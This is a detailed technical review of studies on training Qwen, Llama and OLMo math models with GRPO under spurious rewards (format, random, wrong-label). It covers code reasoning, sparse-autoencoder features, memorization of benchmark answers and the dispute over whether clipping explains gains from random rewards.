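All the runs used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, and every rollout received a reward of 1 or 0. The runs differed in how they assigned this reward.

The standard rule rewarded responses whose final answer matched the answer key. The majority-vote rule replaced the key with the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question before training, whether or not that answer was correct. For the wrong-label rule, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions whose most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. The format rule rewarded any response with at least one non-empty box. The random rule gave a reward of 1 half the time, regardless of the response.

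Shao and colleagues' wrong-label rule rewards only one particular wrong answer to each question, which the model already gives often. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a study that reuses several of these rewards, also includes an inverted reward for any answer except the correct one. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of their wrong labels are close to the right answers, so the rule reinforces working that is mostly sound. It also acts partly as a format reward, because the answer must be parseable. In their slides, they add that a few "wrong" labels were variants of the correct answer that the extractor had failed to recognize. The wrong-label run also used a different and probably harder set of questions, so the reward was not the only change.

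The random reward is a cleaner test because, as co-author Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, it is the only one of these rewards that does not depend on what the model writes.

The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent. The scores after 300 steps are the untrained model's 49.4% plus the reported gains. The last column compares these scores with the 69.0% the untrained model gets without a template.

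| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 | +9.5 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 | +7.5 |
| Wrong label | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 | +4.5 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 | +1.8 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 | −5.8 |

The first three rewards had produced nearly all their gains by step 150. After that, random rewards overtook format rewards, as the random run kept improving and the format run lost about 8 points. The finding that random rewards beat format rewards therefore depends on when training stops. Earlier accounts of the project also differ on which of the two did better. Interconnects reports gains of 19.8 points for format and 15.8 for random rewards, while Chandak and colleagues quote an abstract with 16.4 for format and 21.4 for random.

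Shao and colleagues also varied the probability that a rollout received the random reward. At 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a step receives a reward, so all advantages are zero in almost every group. At zero probability, the model did not change. Shao and colleagues propose that a bias in GRPO's clipping rule explains the gains, but this is disputed.

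On AMC, a second set of competition problems, the paper's text reports gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, wrong labels and random rewards. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, which must be a copying error. The plotted curves are more reliable and show improvement under every reward. Random rewards helped the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B less, taking more than 100 steps to have an effect and adding only 4.9 points on AMC.

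### What a better starting prompt leaves

Removing the template alone brings the model to 69.0%. From that baseline, rewarding correct answers adds 9.5 points, and random rewards add about a fifth as much. Training with the format reward leaves the model below that baseline.

The 69.0% comes from Liu and colleagues' evaluation, which may differ from this one. However, the untrained model scored almost the same, 68.8%, with Shao and colleagues' filler prompt. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with several other prompts, three of the runs started at different accuracies but ended at similar ones, as in Liu and colleagues' template experiments.

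Much of the format reward's gain may come from making more answers readable to the extractor. Under Qwen's default prompt, the extractor found an answer in 78.9% of the untrained model's responses. If the other responses had been correct at the same rate, making them readable would have added about 13 points, close to the 13.8 that the format reward added. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because a model is more likely to fail to finish when a problem is hard.

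However, a prompt can improve more than readability. With the filler text, the extractor could read 84.1% of responses, only 5 points more than with the default prompt, but the share of readable responses with a correct answer rose from 63% to 82%. The default prompt must therefore have made the solutions worse, as well as making some answers unreadable to the extractor.

### Other models and newer problems

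Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, and the results varied by model family. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that started at 41.6% accuracy, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and improved only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved only when the reward carried some information about correctness. Format and wrong-label rewards lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of OLMo2, and the largest loss in their main comparison was 11.5 points.

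Since the rewards were the same, they can't by themselves explain the gains on Qwen. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits that each family acquired in pretraining, in particular the Qwen mathematics models' habit of reasoning in code. Smaller models benefited less often, which they attribute to these models retaining less from pretraining. A model can also fail to improve because it has little left to gain. Two Qwen models that had already gone through reinforcement learning barely improved even when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers.

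On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when trained with rewards for correct answers and about 10 points with each of the format, wrong-label and random rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per question and warn that differences of less than about 2 points may be noise, which could explain some of the smaller gains on the 2025 test. They suspect that the other rewards helped less on that test because its questions are less similar to what the model learned in pretraining. Another possible reason is that the model's training data included questions from the 2024 test.

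### Format alone, step by step

Xin and colleagues, whose length reward penalized responses that were too short or too long, also trained models with a reward for format alone. Their format rule is stricter than checking for a boxed answer, because a symbolic algebra program must be able to parse the answer as a mathematical expression. They compared this reward with a correctness reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using average accuracy across MATH-500, AMC and the 2024 AIME.

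The format-only and correctness runs improved together for about 15 steps, by which point the model had made roughly 85% of its total gain. The format-only run then leveled off and had barely moved after 100 steps. Average accuracy ultimately rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward alone and to 53.0% with the correctness reward, so format alone produced 91% of the correctness run's gain.

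Xin and colleagues' main results use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. This made the untrained model look weaker than it needed to. It scored 50.8% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, but 61.7% when they sampled tokens at random with a moderate temperature of 0.6. Format training raised the score by about 22 points with greedy decoding and 8.4 points with sampling.

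For the second case, they also report how often the format was right. The last column of the table is accuracy divided by that rate, which assumes that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

| Training | Correct answer | Right format | Correct among those in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 70.1% | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses | 71.3% | 95.0% | 75.1% |
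| Correctness reward | 74.0% | 95.0% | 77.9% |

Format training mostly increased the share of usable answers. Among those answers, accuracy rose by 2 points, compared with 7 points under the correctness reward. Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted responses worked about as well as rewarding format, even though it never penalized bad responses. Fine-tuning on existing worked solutions lowered accuracy to 51.3%. Xin and colleagues conclude that learning from the model's current outputs matters more here than reinforcement learning itself.

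### Adding length, and changing the model

When Xin and colleagues added a length reward to the format reward, the average score reached 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the correctness reward. The model trained on format and length solved 10 of the 30 AIME questions and the model trained on correctness solved 8, a difference that accounts for 2.2 of the 3.8 points. In a second pair of runs, which used the MATH training set, format and length led by 55.7% to 52.1%. The models tied on MATH-500, and the one trained on correctness did better on AMC. The whole lead came from four more AIME questions, each answered once with greedy decoding. These results support the view that the two rewards performed similarly, but not that format and length are better.

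The result also holds less well outside the Qwen family. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same three benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the gain from the correctness reward each model got from the format reward alone.

| Model | Untrained | Format | Format and length | Correctness | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 87% |
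| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 44% |

A format reward alone falls well behind on the Llama and Mistral models. DeepSeek-Math is an exception, but its starting score of 0.3% suggests that it could hardly produce a readable answer under the Qwen template, which Xin and colleagues used for every model. A reward for readable answers would therefore help it a great deal.

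Xin and colleagues emphasize that training with format and length rewards reaches more than 90% of the performance of correctness training in every model family. They compare final scores, which include what the model could already do. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reaches 87% of the correctness-trained score before either kind of training. Format and length rewards produce 78% of the gain from correctness training in that model and 85% in the Llama model.

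Shao and colleagues found that their Llama models gained little or nothing from format rewards. The two studies' Llama results are not directly comparable, because Xin and colleagues started from a version with extra mathematical training. They expect limited gains when the base model is weak at the task.

They also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three benchmarks that they consider free of contamination, including the 2025 AIME. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with format alone, 16.3% with correctness and 18.8% with format and length. On AIME, the model solved one of the 30 questions before training and five after training with either format or correctness. The 13-point gain from format is much larger than any Shao and colleagues found on the same test with a reward other than correctness. But the model made only one greedy attempt at each question, so a gain of four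 questions is weak evidence of a real difference.

Format training averaged 42.7% on four science and programming benchmarks, compared with 37.8% for correctness training and 36.2% before training. Training on both format and length averaged 47.5%. Most of its lead over correctness training comes from CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's output, where it scored 57.6% and correctness training scored 20.9%. Without CruxEval, their averages are 44.1% and 43.4%. Lyu's results outside mathematics are a reason to check where the models put their answers before drawing strong conclusions from these gaps.

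Xin and colleagues think that all these rewards merely bring out knowledge the model already had. As evidence, they report that the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed. On MATH-500, that share was 94.0% before training and at most 94.4% afterward, but a score that high leaves little room for a difference. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7% with the format reward (one more question) and to 73.3% with the correctness reward (three more).

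### A format control with a single training question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled each training batch with copies of one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could usually do every step except the last, a cube root. A model can learn little new mathematics from one question, so this setup is useful for a format control. In the control runs, a response earned the reward whenever the verifier could read a final answer, correct or not.

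| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One | Format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| One | Correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 | Format | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| 1,209 | Correct answer | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on one question with a format reward produced 80% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of its average gain across benchmarks. The model trained with the correctness reward scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500, but both models boxed their answers about equally often, so the extra points did not come from more boxing. Training on 1,209 questions instead of one made little difference with either reward.

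The format reward probably did more than move answers into boxes. When Wang and colleagues had another language model look for a correct answer anywhere in the response, the untrained Qwen model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its 36.0% with the usual grading program. Lyu's base models often stated a correct answer outside the box, but this model rarely did. About 40% of its responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can use up the token limit before the model reaches an answer, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A reward for a readable answer would teach the Qwen model to stop repeating itself and finish, which can yield more correct answers without any new mathematical skill.

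Shao and colleagues separately tested a reward that was zero if a response repeated any string more than ten times. Training with it improved both of Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models gained little or got worse.

The score after format training is only 3.6 points above the 61.8% that the untrained model reached without a template. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution written by the model. This alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, more than Shao and colleagues' model reached with format, random or wrong-label rewards. The four examples that Qwen's developers supply gave only 59.2%, so finding such an effective prompt takes some searching. Training the model on the sail problem gave 79.2%.

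### Wrong labels and no reward at all

Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key for the sail problem. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's best MATH-500 score with each label.

| Label | Relation to the true answer (about 12.7) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | Slightly off, the label in the dataset | 74.8% |
| 12.7 | Correct to one decimal | 73.4% |
| 4 | Wrong, but the model sometimes gives it | 57.0% |
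| 929725 | Wrong, and the model almost never gives it | 64.4% |

A slightly wrong label did no harm. A plausible wrong label did more harm than an absurd one, probably because the model could learn to produce the plausible answer. With the absurd label, no response earns the correctness reward, so that reward provides no training signal, but the model still improved by 28 points.

The likely source is another term in the training objective. Wang and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread probability over more tokens. Training with that bonus alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4% after 20 steps, but with more training the outputs became random and accuracy fell to zero. They suspect that the early gain comes from repairing the format, but did not test this. Less predictable text would also be less repetitive.

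Correct labels still helped when the model trained on many questions. With 1,209 questions and no label errors, its accuracy was 73.6%. It fell to 71.8% when Wang and colleagues corrupted 60% of the labels and to 67.8% when they corrupted 90%, slightly above the 65.0% from format alone. Training therefore works even with many wrong labels, partly because much of the gain doesn't depend on the labels.

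### Equal scores, different causes

Swapping rewards can show that a gain does not require feedback on correctness. The evidence for this is strong for Qwen's mathematics models, at least under their default prompt. The comparison also shows roughly how much the correctness reward adds, such as the 7.4 points in the single-question runs. It doesn't divide the gain exactly, because a model rewarded for correct answers may change in different ways from the start.

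Accuracy alone does not show what caused a gain. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 65.4% with an entropy bonus and two standard penalties but no reward, the same score it reached with the format reward. The model may have learned to finish its answers in both cases, or two different changes may have led to the same score by coincidence. Gains from spurious rewards may also come from more code reasoning or from the recall of memorized answers, the explanation *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors. Chen and colleagues argue that such rewards can help even without contamination.

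A failure to improve is just as hard to interpret. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the sail problem without the entropy bonus, it scored 54.8% on MATH-500. The model that Wang and colleagues released scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Since a difference in training settings lowered a Qwen model's score by 16 points, settings may also explain some of the cases where Llama and OLMo did not improve.

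In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend using spurious rewards as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families. Each of their training runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so adding a format-only or random control roughly doubles the compute an experiment needs.

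## Tracing what changes in the answers and inside the network

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a mathematics problem by writing a Python program, even when it has no way to run one. Shao and colleagues, who call this code reasoning, found that it became more common under every spurious reward they tried and proposed it as one of the main sources of the gains. Comparing a model before and after training can show that a behavior became more common as the score rose, but testing whether the behavior raised the score requires an intervention, such as forcing the model to write code or penalizing it for doing so.

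### A program that never runs

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model writes the distance formula, a short Python program that applies it, the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and finally the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The model had no interpreter, so it generated the output one token at a time, but the number is correct to 14 decimal places.

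Before training, 65.0% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained code, which Shao and colleagues detected by searching for the word "python". Format and wrong-label rewards raised that share to around 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. When the reward required a correct answer, code also became more common at first, then less common as the model's prose solutions improved.

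The untrained model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 28.0% of those without. The first version of the paper also gives the second figure as 35.0% in a table and 29% in an appendix. Only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%, given that 65% of responses had code and 35% did not: $0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$. The 35.0% in the table is probably the share of responses without code, copied into the wrong row.

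This gap is only a correlation, and repetition may explain some of it. Wang and colleagues report that about 20% of this model's responses to MATH-500 end in repetition, and Shao and colleagues observed that responses with code often avoid repetition.

### Which problems improved

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before and after training, then counted how many more it solved in each group. Problems where the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain on average across the five rewards, but this share varied widely between rewards. The table gives the net number of additional problems solved after 150 steps, calculated from the paper's group sizes and accuracies.

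| Reward | Total | Prose to code | Prose both times | Code both times | Code to prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 144 | 36 | 62 | 14 | 32 |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| Wrong label | 121 | 71 | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 8 | 21 | −2 |
| Random | 78 | 64 | 16 | −9 | 7 |

The move to code accounts for 82% of the gain from random rewards and 75% of the gain from format rewards, but only 25% of the gain from correct ones. With correct rewards, the model used code in fewer than half of its responses by this point, and most of the improvement came from problems it now solved in prose.

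The counts show where the gains occurred, but the change of method may not have caused them. If the untrained model had used code for every problem and kept its 60.9% accuracy on code answers, its overall score would have risen by 11.5 points. The format reward added 22.0 points by step 150. Under that reward, the model reached 78.3% accuracy on problems where it switched to code, compared with 67.5% on those it had answered in code all along. The problems where it switched may have been easier ones that it had previously failed to finish. The model also improved sharply on the few problems it kept answering in prose. Under random rewards, it solved 31 of 33 such problems, up from 15.

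For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern is reversed. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its responses. It was correct in 39.9% of those responses and 61.5% of the ones without code. Problems on which it switched from code to prose accounted for 93.9% of its average gain. The same kind of training can therefore make code more or less common, depending on which method already works better for the model.

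### Forcing code and forbidding it

In the first intervention, Shao and colleagues made models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python". This helped both Qwen mathematics models, but most of the other models did worse. The table gives each model's MATH-500 accuracy, in percent, without and with this sentence, and how often the model used code without it.

| Model | Responses with code | Usual prompt | Forced Python | Change |
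|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 36.2 | 60.4 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 3.0 | 13.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 | −2.8 |

The forced sentence does more than change how often a model uses code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code almost every time, so switching its few remaining prose answers to code should have lowered its score by less than 2 points, but the score fell by 19.4. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the meaningless filler prompt raised the score more than the forced sentence did, even though it contains no request for Python. The gain from the forced sentence is therefore weaker evidence that code helps than it first appears.

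Shao and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its responses. Both Qwen math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced sentence, while the other models improved little. A reward for code alone is therefore enough to improve these two models, though training could also have changed other habits, such as repetition.

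A third intervention kept the original rewards but withheld them from responses containing "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That result supports the code explanation, but the score could also have stayed flat because losses from using less code offset gains in prose accuracy. The restriction pushes the model toward prose, where it began with only 28.0% accuracy. If it largely stopped using code and still scored about 49%, its prose solutions must have improved.

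The other rewards still produced gains when combined with the restriction. Wrong labels raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, although the gains on AMC and the AIME were smaller. Correct rewards also still worked. More code cannot explain these gains, and Shao and colleagues suggest that reduced repetition may partly explain them.

Forbidding code even helped some models that used it badly. The fine-tuned model OLMo2-7B-SFT had become worse under format and wrong-label rewards. When these rewards excluded responses with Python, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-label reward. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues describe code reasoning as a case study of one habit that training can amplify.

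Spurious rewards also improved a model that hardly uses code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested such rewards on logic problems, and a Llama model improved on two of the tasks. The model almost never wrote code on either task, before or after training.

### Replacing a few tokens

A model's change of method can begin with a few token choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested this by combining a base model with its trained version during generation. At each position, the software used the trained model's most probable token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The two differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing the tokens there recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

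This intervention changes the text itself, and it shows that the base model can write most of a solution once the trained model has chosen a few tokens. Those choices are not necessarily superficial, because a single token can start a program, introduce a different equation or end a solution. The method also needs the trained model throughout, to determine where the two models disagree and what to write there.

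### Formatting features inside the network

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of training inside the network. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which processes each token through 28 layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. They compared these activations at 13 points during 600 steps of GRPO. The reward required a correct number inside a box or answer tags, so answers had to be parseable as well as correct.

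Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognizable in the text, such as a line break. Separate autoencoders would number their features arbitrarily, so the team trained a single one, with 12,288 features, on activations from the whole run.

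The features that strengthened most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting phrases and to names and units from the problem. The largest changes were in layer 27, near the output, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues describe the strengthened features as formatting scaffolds. But the strengthening of the arithmetic operator feature, one of the largest changes, could reflect more calculation as well as a different layout.

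The scores give clearer evidence of a change in format. For the last row of the table, Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

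Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. The reported intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the lenient gain is four problems. A similar gap appeared when training and test problems came from different sets, with a model trained on GSM8K gaining 13 points on MATH-500 under strict scoring and 3 under lenient scoring.

Adding the features, without any reinforcement learning, matched the effect of training. Du and colleagues write in their abstract that this recovers around 80% of the gain, but in the detailed results the altered model does slightly better than the trained one. They tried adding the features at four strengths and highlight the best result, but the strongest setting reduced accuracy to almost zero. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak in accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that strengthening these features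 is enough to make the model put its answers in the required form, but not that training works only by strengthening them.

In another intervention, Du and colleagues removed a set of features that seemed important for arithmetic from the trained model, which lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a comparison set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 1 point. In other tests, removing the arithmetic set lowered accuracy by more than 30 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is consistent. The trained model needs these features to calculate, but adding them to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training.

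Longer training improved the answers as well as their format. Over 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers ended up in the required form. Strict accuracy was then also 40.8%, so strict scoring no longer rejected any correct answers because of their format. The format had changed quickly early in training, while the mathematics improved slowly, so studies that stop after a few hundred steps may find mostly format gains even when more training would also improve the answers.

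The improvement may still consist of solving familiar kinds of problems more reliably. Du and colleagues selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, taking the most probable token each time. When they sampled 64 responses per problem from the model from before reinforcement learning, it solved all 29 at least once, and its pass@1 was already 23.5%.

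Performance on the training questions can be misleading. In one of their runs, responses to those questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving only an answer in its tags, but the reward stayed high. The reward required correct answers, so the model had probably memorized many of them. The same model still wrote solutions of normal length for new questions.

### Searching for memorized answers

A model could also have memorized test answers before reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that spurious rewards prompt Qwen models to recall benchmark answers that leaked into their pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for where in the network such recall might happen and locates the trigger in layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with later layers adapting to the recalled answer.

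Part of the evidence is correlational. The researchers compared questions they considered leaked with questions the model seemed to solve by reasoning. Activations for the two groups diverged most at layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier separated them best at layer 20. During training on wrong labels, MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. Llama and OLMo models did not show this combination.

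The study's weak point is that it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterward. A question could meet that definition because the model stopped repeating itself, switched to code or put its answer where the extractor could find it. The differences between the groups might reflect any of these changes.

The researchers also copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and can store facts, recovered more accuracy than copying the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. Accuracy stayed high when they copied from the early layers through layer 20, then fell sharply at layer 21. This suggests that the necessary information is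 present by layer 20, but because accuracy was already high when they copied from the early layers, the result does not show that the information originates in layers 18 to 20.

In a more specific test, the researchers returned the feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model to their values before training. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the comparison questions hardly changed. Resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions by 6 points. The score on LiveMathBench, which the study considers free of leaks, stayed at 70% under every reset.

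These results suggest that training changed something in the middle layers that matters for this group of questions. However, the untrained model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions, which were selected because that model got them wrong. Differences in sampling or answer extraction could explain this, but the high score makes it harder to conclude that the model could answer them only after training had activated its memory. The trained middle layers were also not enough by themselves on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions. Keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% accuracy on the leaked questions, below the untrained model's 50%.

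In another intervention, the researchers strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer while the model wrote its answers. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated test by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. The neurons were chosen partly for promoting tokens in the correct answer, so changing them could affect a calculated answer as well as a memorized one. But the changes had no consistent effect on leak-free problems, which makes the memory explanation more plausible.

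Finally, the researchers built an audit that weakens neurons only when a classifier flags a question as possibly leaked. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly, the classifier flagged 79, and weakening the neurons made 19 of those answers wrong. The other 60 stayed correct, either because they did not depend on memory or because enough of the memory remained intact. The classifier flagged no questions from the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench, so those scores did not change, and the audit did not test whether weakening the neurons would have lowered them.

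## Can random rewards teach anything? The theory and the dispute over clipping

Random rewards are the hardest spurious rewards to explain. Format and wrong-label rewards favor some responses over others, but random rewards don't depend on the response, so on average they should teach the model nothing. Shao and colleagues reported large gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and attributed the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. Other researchers have since tested that explanation, with conflicting results.

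### Why the average update is zero

The advantages within a group always sum to zero, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a separate coin flip decides each reward, every rollout has the same expected reward, so its expected advantage is zero, whatever it contains. Without clipping, the expected update is zero too.

Shao and colleagues use this argument to rule out the explanation that random rewards help because most of the responses they reward are correct. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, and the two effects cancel.

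The model's weights still change. Chen and colleagues calculate that in a group of 16 with coin-flip rewards, the average size of an advantage is about 0.97. Each update therefore pushes the model in a direction that depends on chance. Over many updates the model takes a random walk, so runs with different seeds can end up far apart.

Gupta and Joshi summarize two studies in which uninformative rewards produced no learning. One used programming tasks with rewards so noisy that they no longer depended on correctness, and the other reversed the rewards for half the questions.

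### How clipping could favor likely tokens

Clipping depends on how far a token's probability has moved since the model wrote the response, so it cannot affect the first update on a batch. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch of 1,024 rollouts, each using 128 of them. By the later updates, some tokens' probabilities had moved by more than the 20% clipping limit.

While a token's probability stays within 20% of its earlier value, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel on average. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping removes the upward pushes but keeps the downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only the upward pushes remain. Clipping therefore tends to pull the token back toward its earlier probability.

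Shao and colleagues argue that this pull favors tokens that are already likely, because the limit leaves them more room to rise. The table compares two tokens under a limit of 0.2. The network computes a raw score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The last two columns show how far a token's raw score must move to reach each limit if the other tokens' scores stay the same.

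| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Score change to lower limit | Score change to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.81 | +1.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | −0.23 | +0.18 |

A random walk reaches the nearer limit more often. For the likely token, that is the lower limit, and past it only updates that raise the token's probability remain. The unlikely token more often reaches the upper limit, where the remaining updates can only lower its probability.

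If this is right, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and the score rises only if that habit makes the model more accurate. This would explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did not. Both often reason in code, but only the mathematics model is more accurate when it does.

### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the code, or they limited training to one update per batch of rollouts, either by enlarging the mini-batch or by shrinking the rollout batch. In a first comparison over 650 steps, code reasoning and accuracy rose together only in the run with clipping. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

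They then repeated the runs with several random seeds. Accuracy improved consistently with clipping, but showed no meaningful improvement on average without it. Accuracy stayed within a narrow range in the runs that changed the batch size, but varied enormously in those that deleted the clipping term, some of which reached high accuracy.

The steady runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they made only one eighth as many updates and so had less opportunity to drift. Deleting the clipping term was the only change that kept the number of updates the same, and the results of those runs varied widely. The evidence for clipping therefore depends heavily on an average over a few very different runs. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version, but the abstract of their 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

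### Is the clipping term large enough?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training questions and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping applied to about 0.1% of tokens on average and never to more than 0.2%.

The two studies may have used different prompts. Chen and colleagues write that their prompt included an instruction to box the answer and that the prompt in Shao and colleagues' earlier study did not. But Shao and colleagues state that they used Qwen's default prompt, which does include that instruction.

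Chen and colleagues also calculated how much clipping could contribute. They split the objective for a response into the sum it would have without clipping and the correction that the upper limit makes:

$$N_{\text{raw}}=\sum_t \rho_t A, \qquad C=\sum_{t:\ \rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $A$ is the response's advantage. With 16 rollouts of 4,096 tokens and the limit active for 0.1% of tokens, their bound gives

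$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|N_{\text{raw}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|C|}\ \gtrsim\ 17.$$

They conclude that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The bound compares only the sizes of the two terms. The raw term is large, but its sign is random, so its effects partly cancel over time, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up. Over $n$ updates, the random part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and the bias in proportion to $n$. If the clipping bias were one seventeenth the size of a typical raw term and always pointed the same way, the two totals would be equal after $17^2 = 289$ updates. The main runs of Shao and colleagues had 2,400 updates (300 steps of eight each).

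This means that the bound alone cannot refute the clipping explanation. The explanation may still be wrong, because the true ratio may be far above 17 and the correction does not always point in the same direction. The figure of 17 also assumes that every token has a probability of at least one in a million. If the minimum is one in ten million, the same formula no longer guarantees that the raw term is larger.

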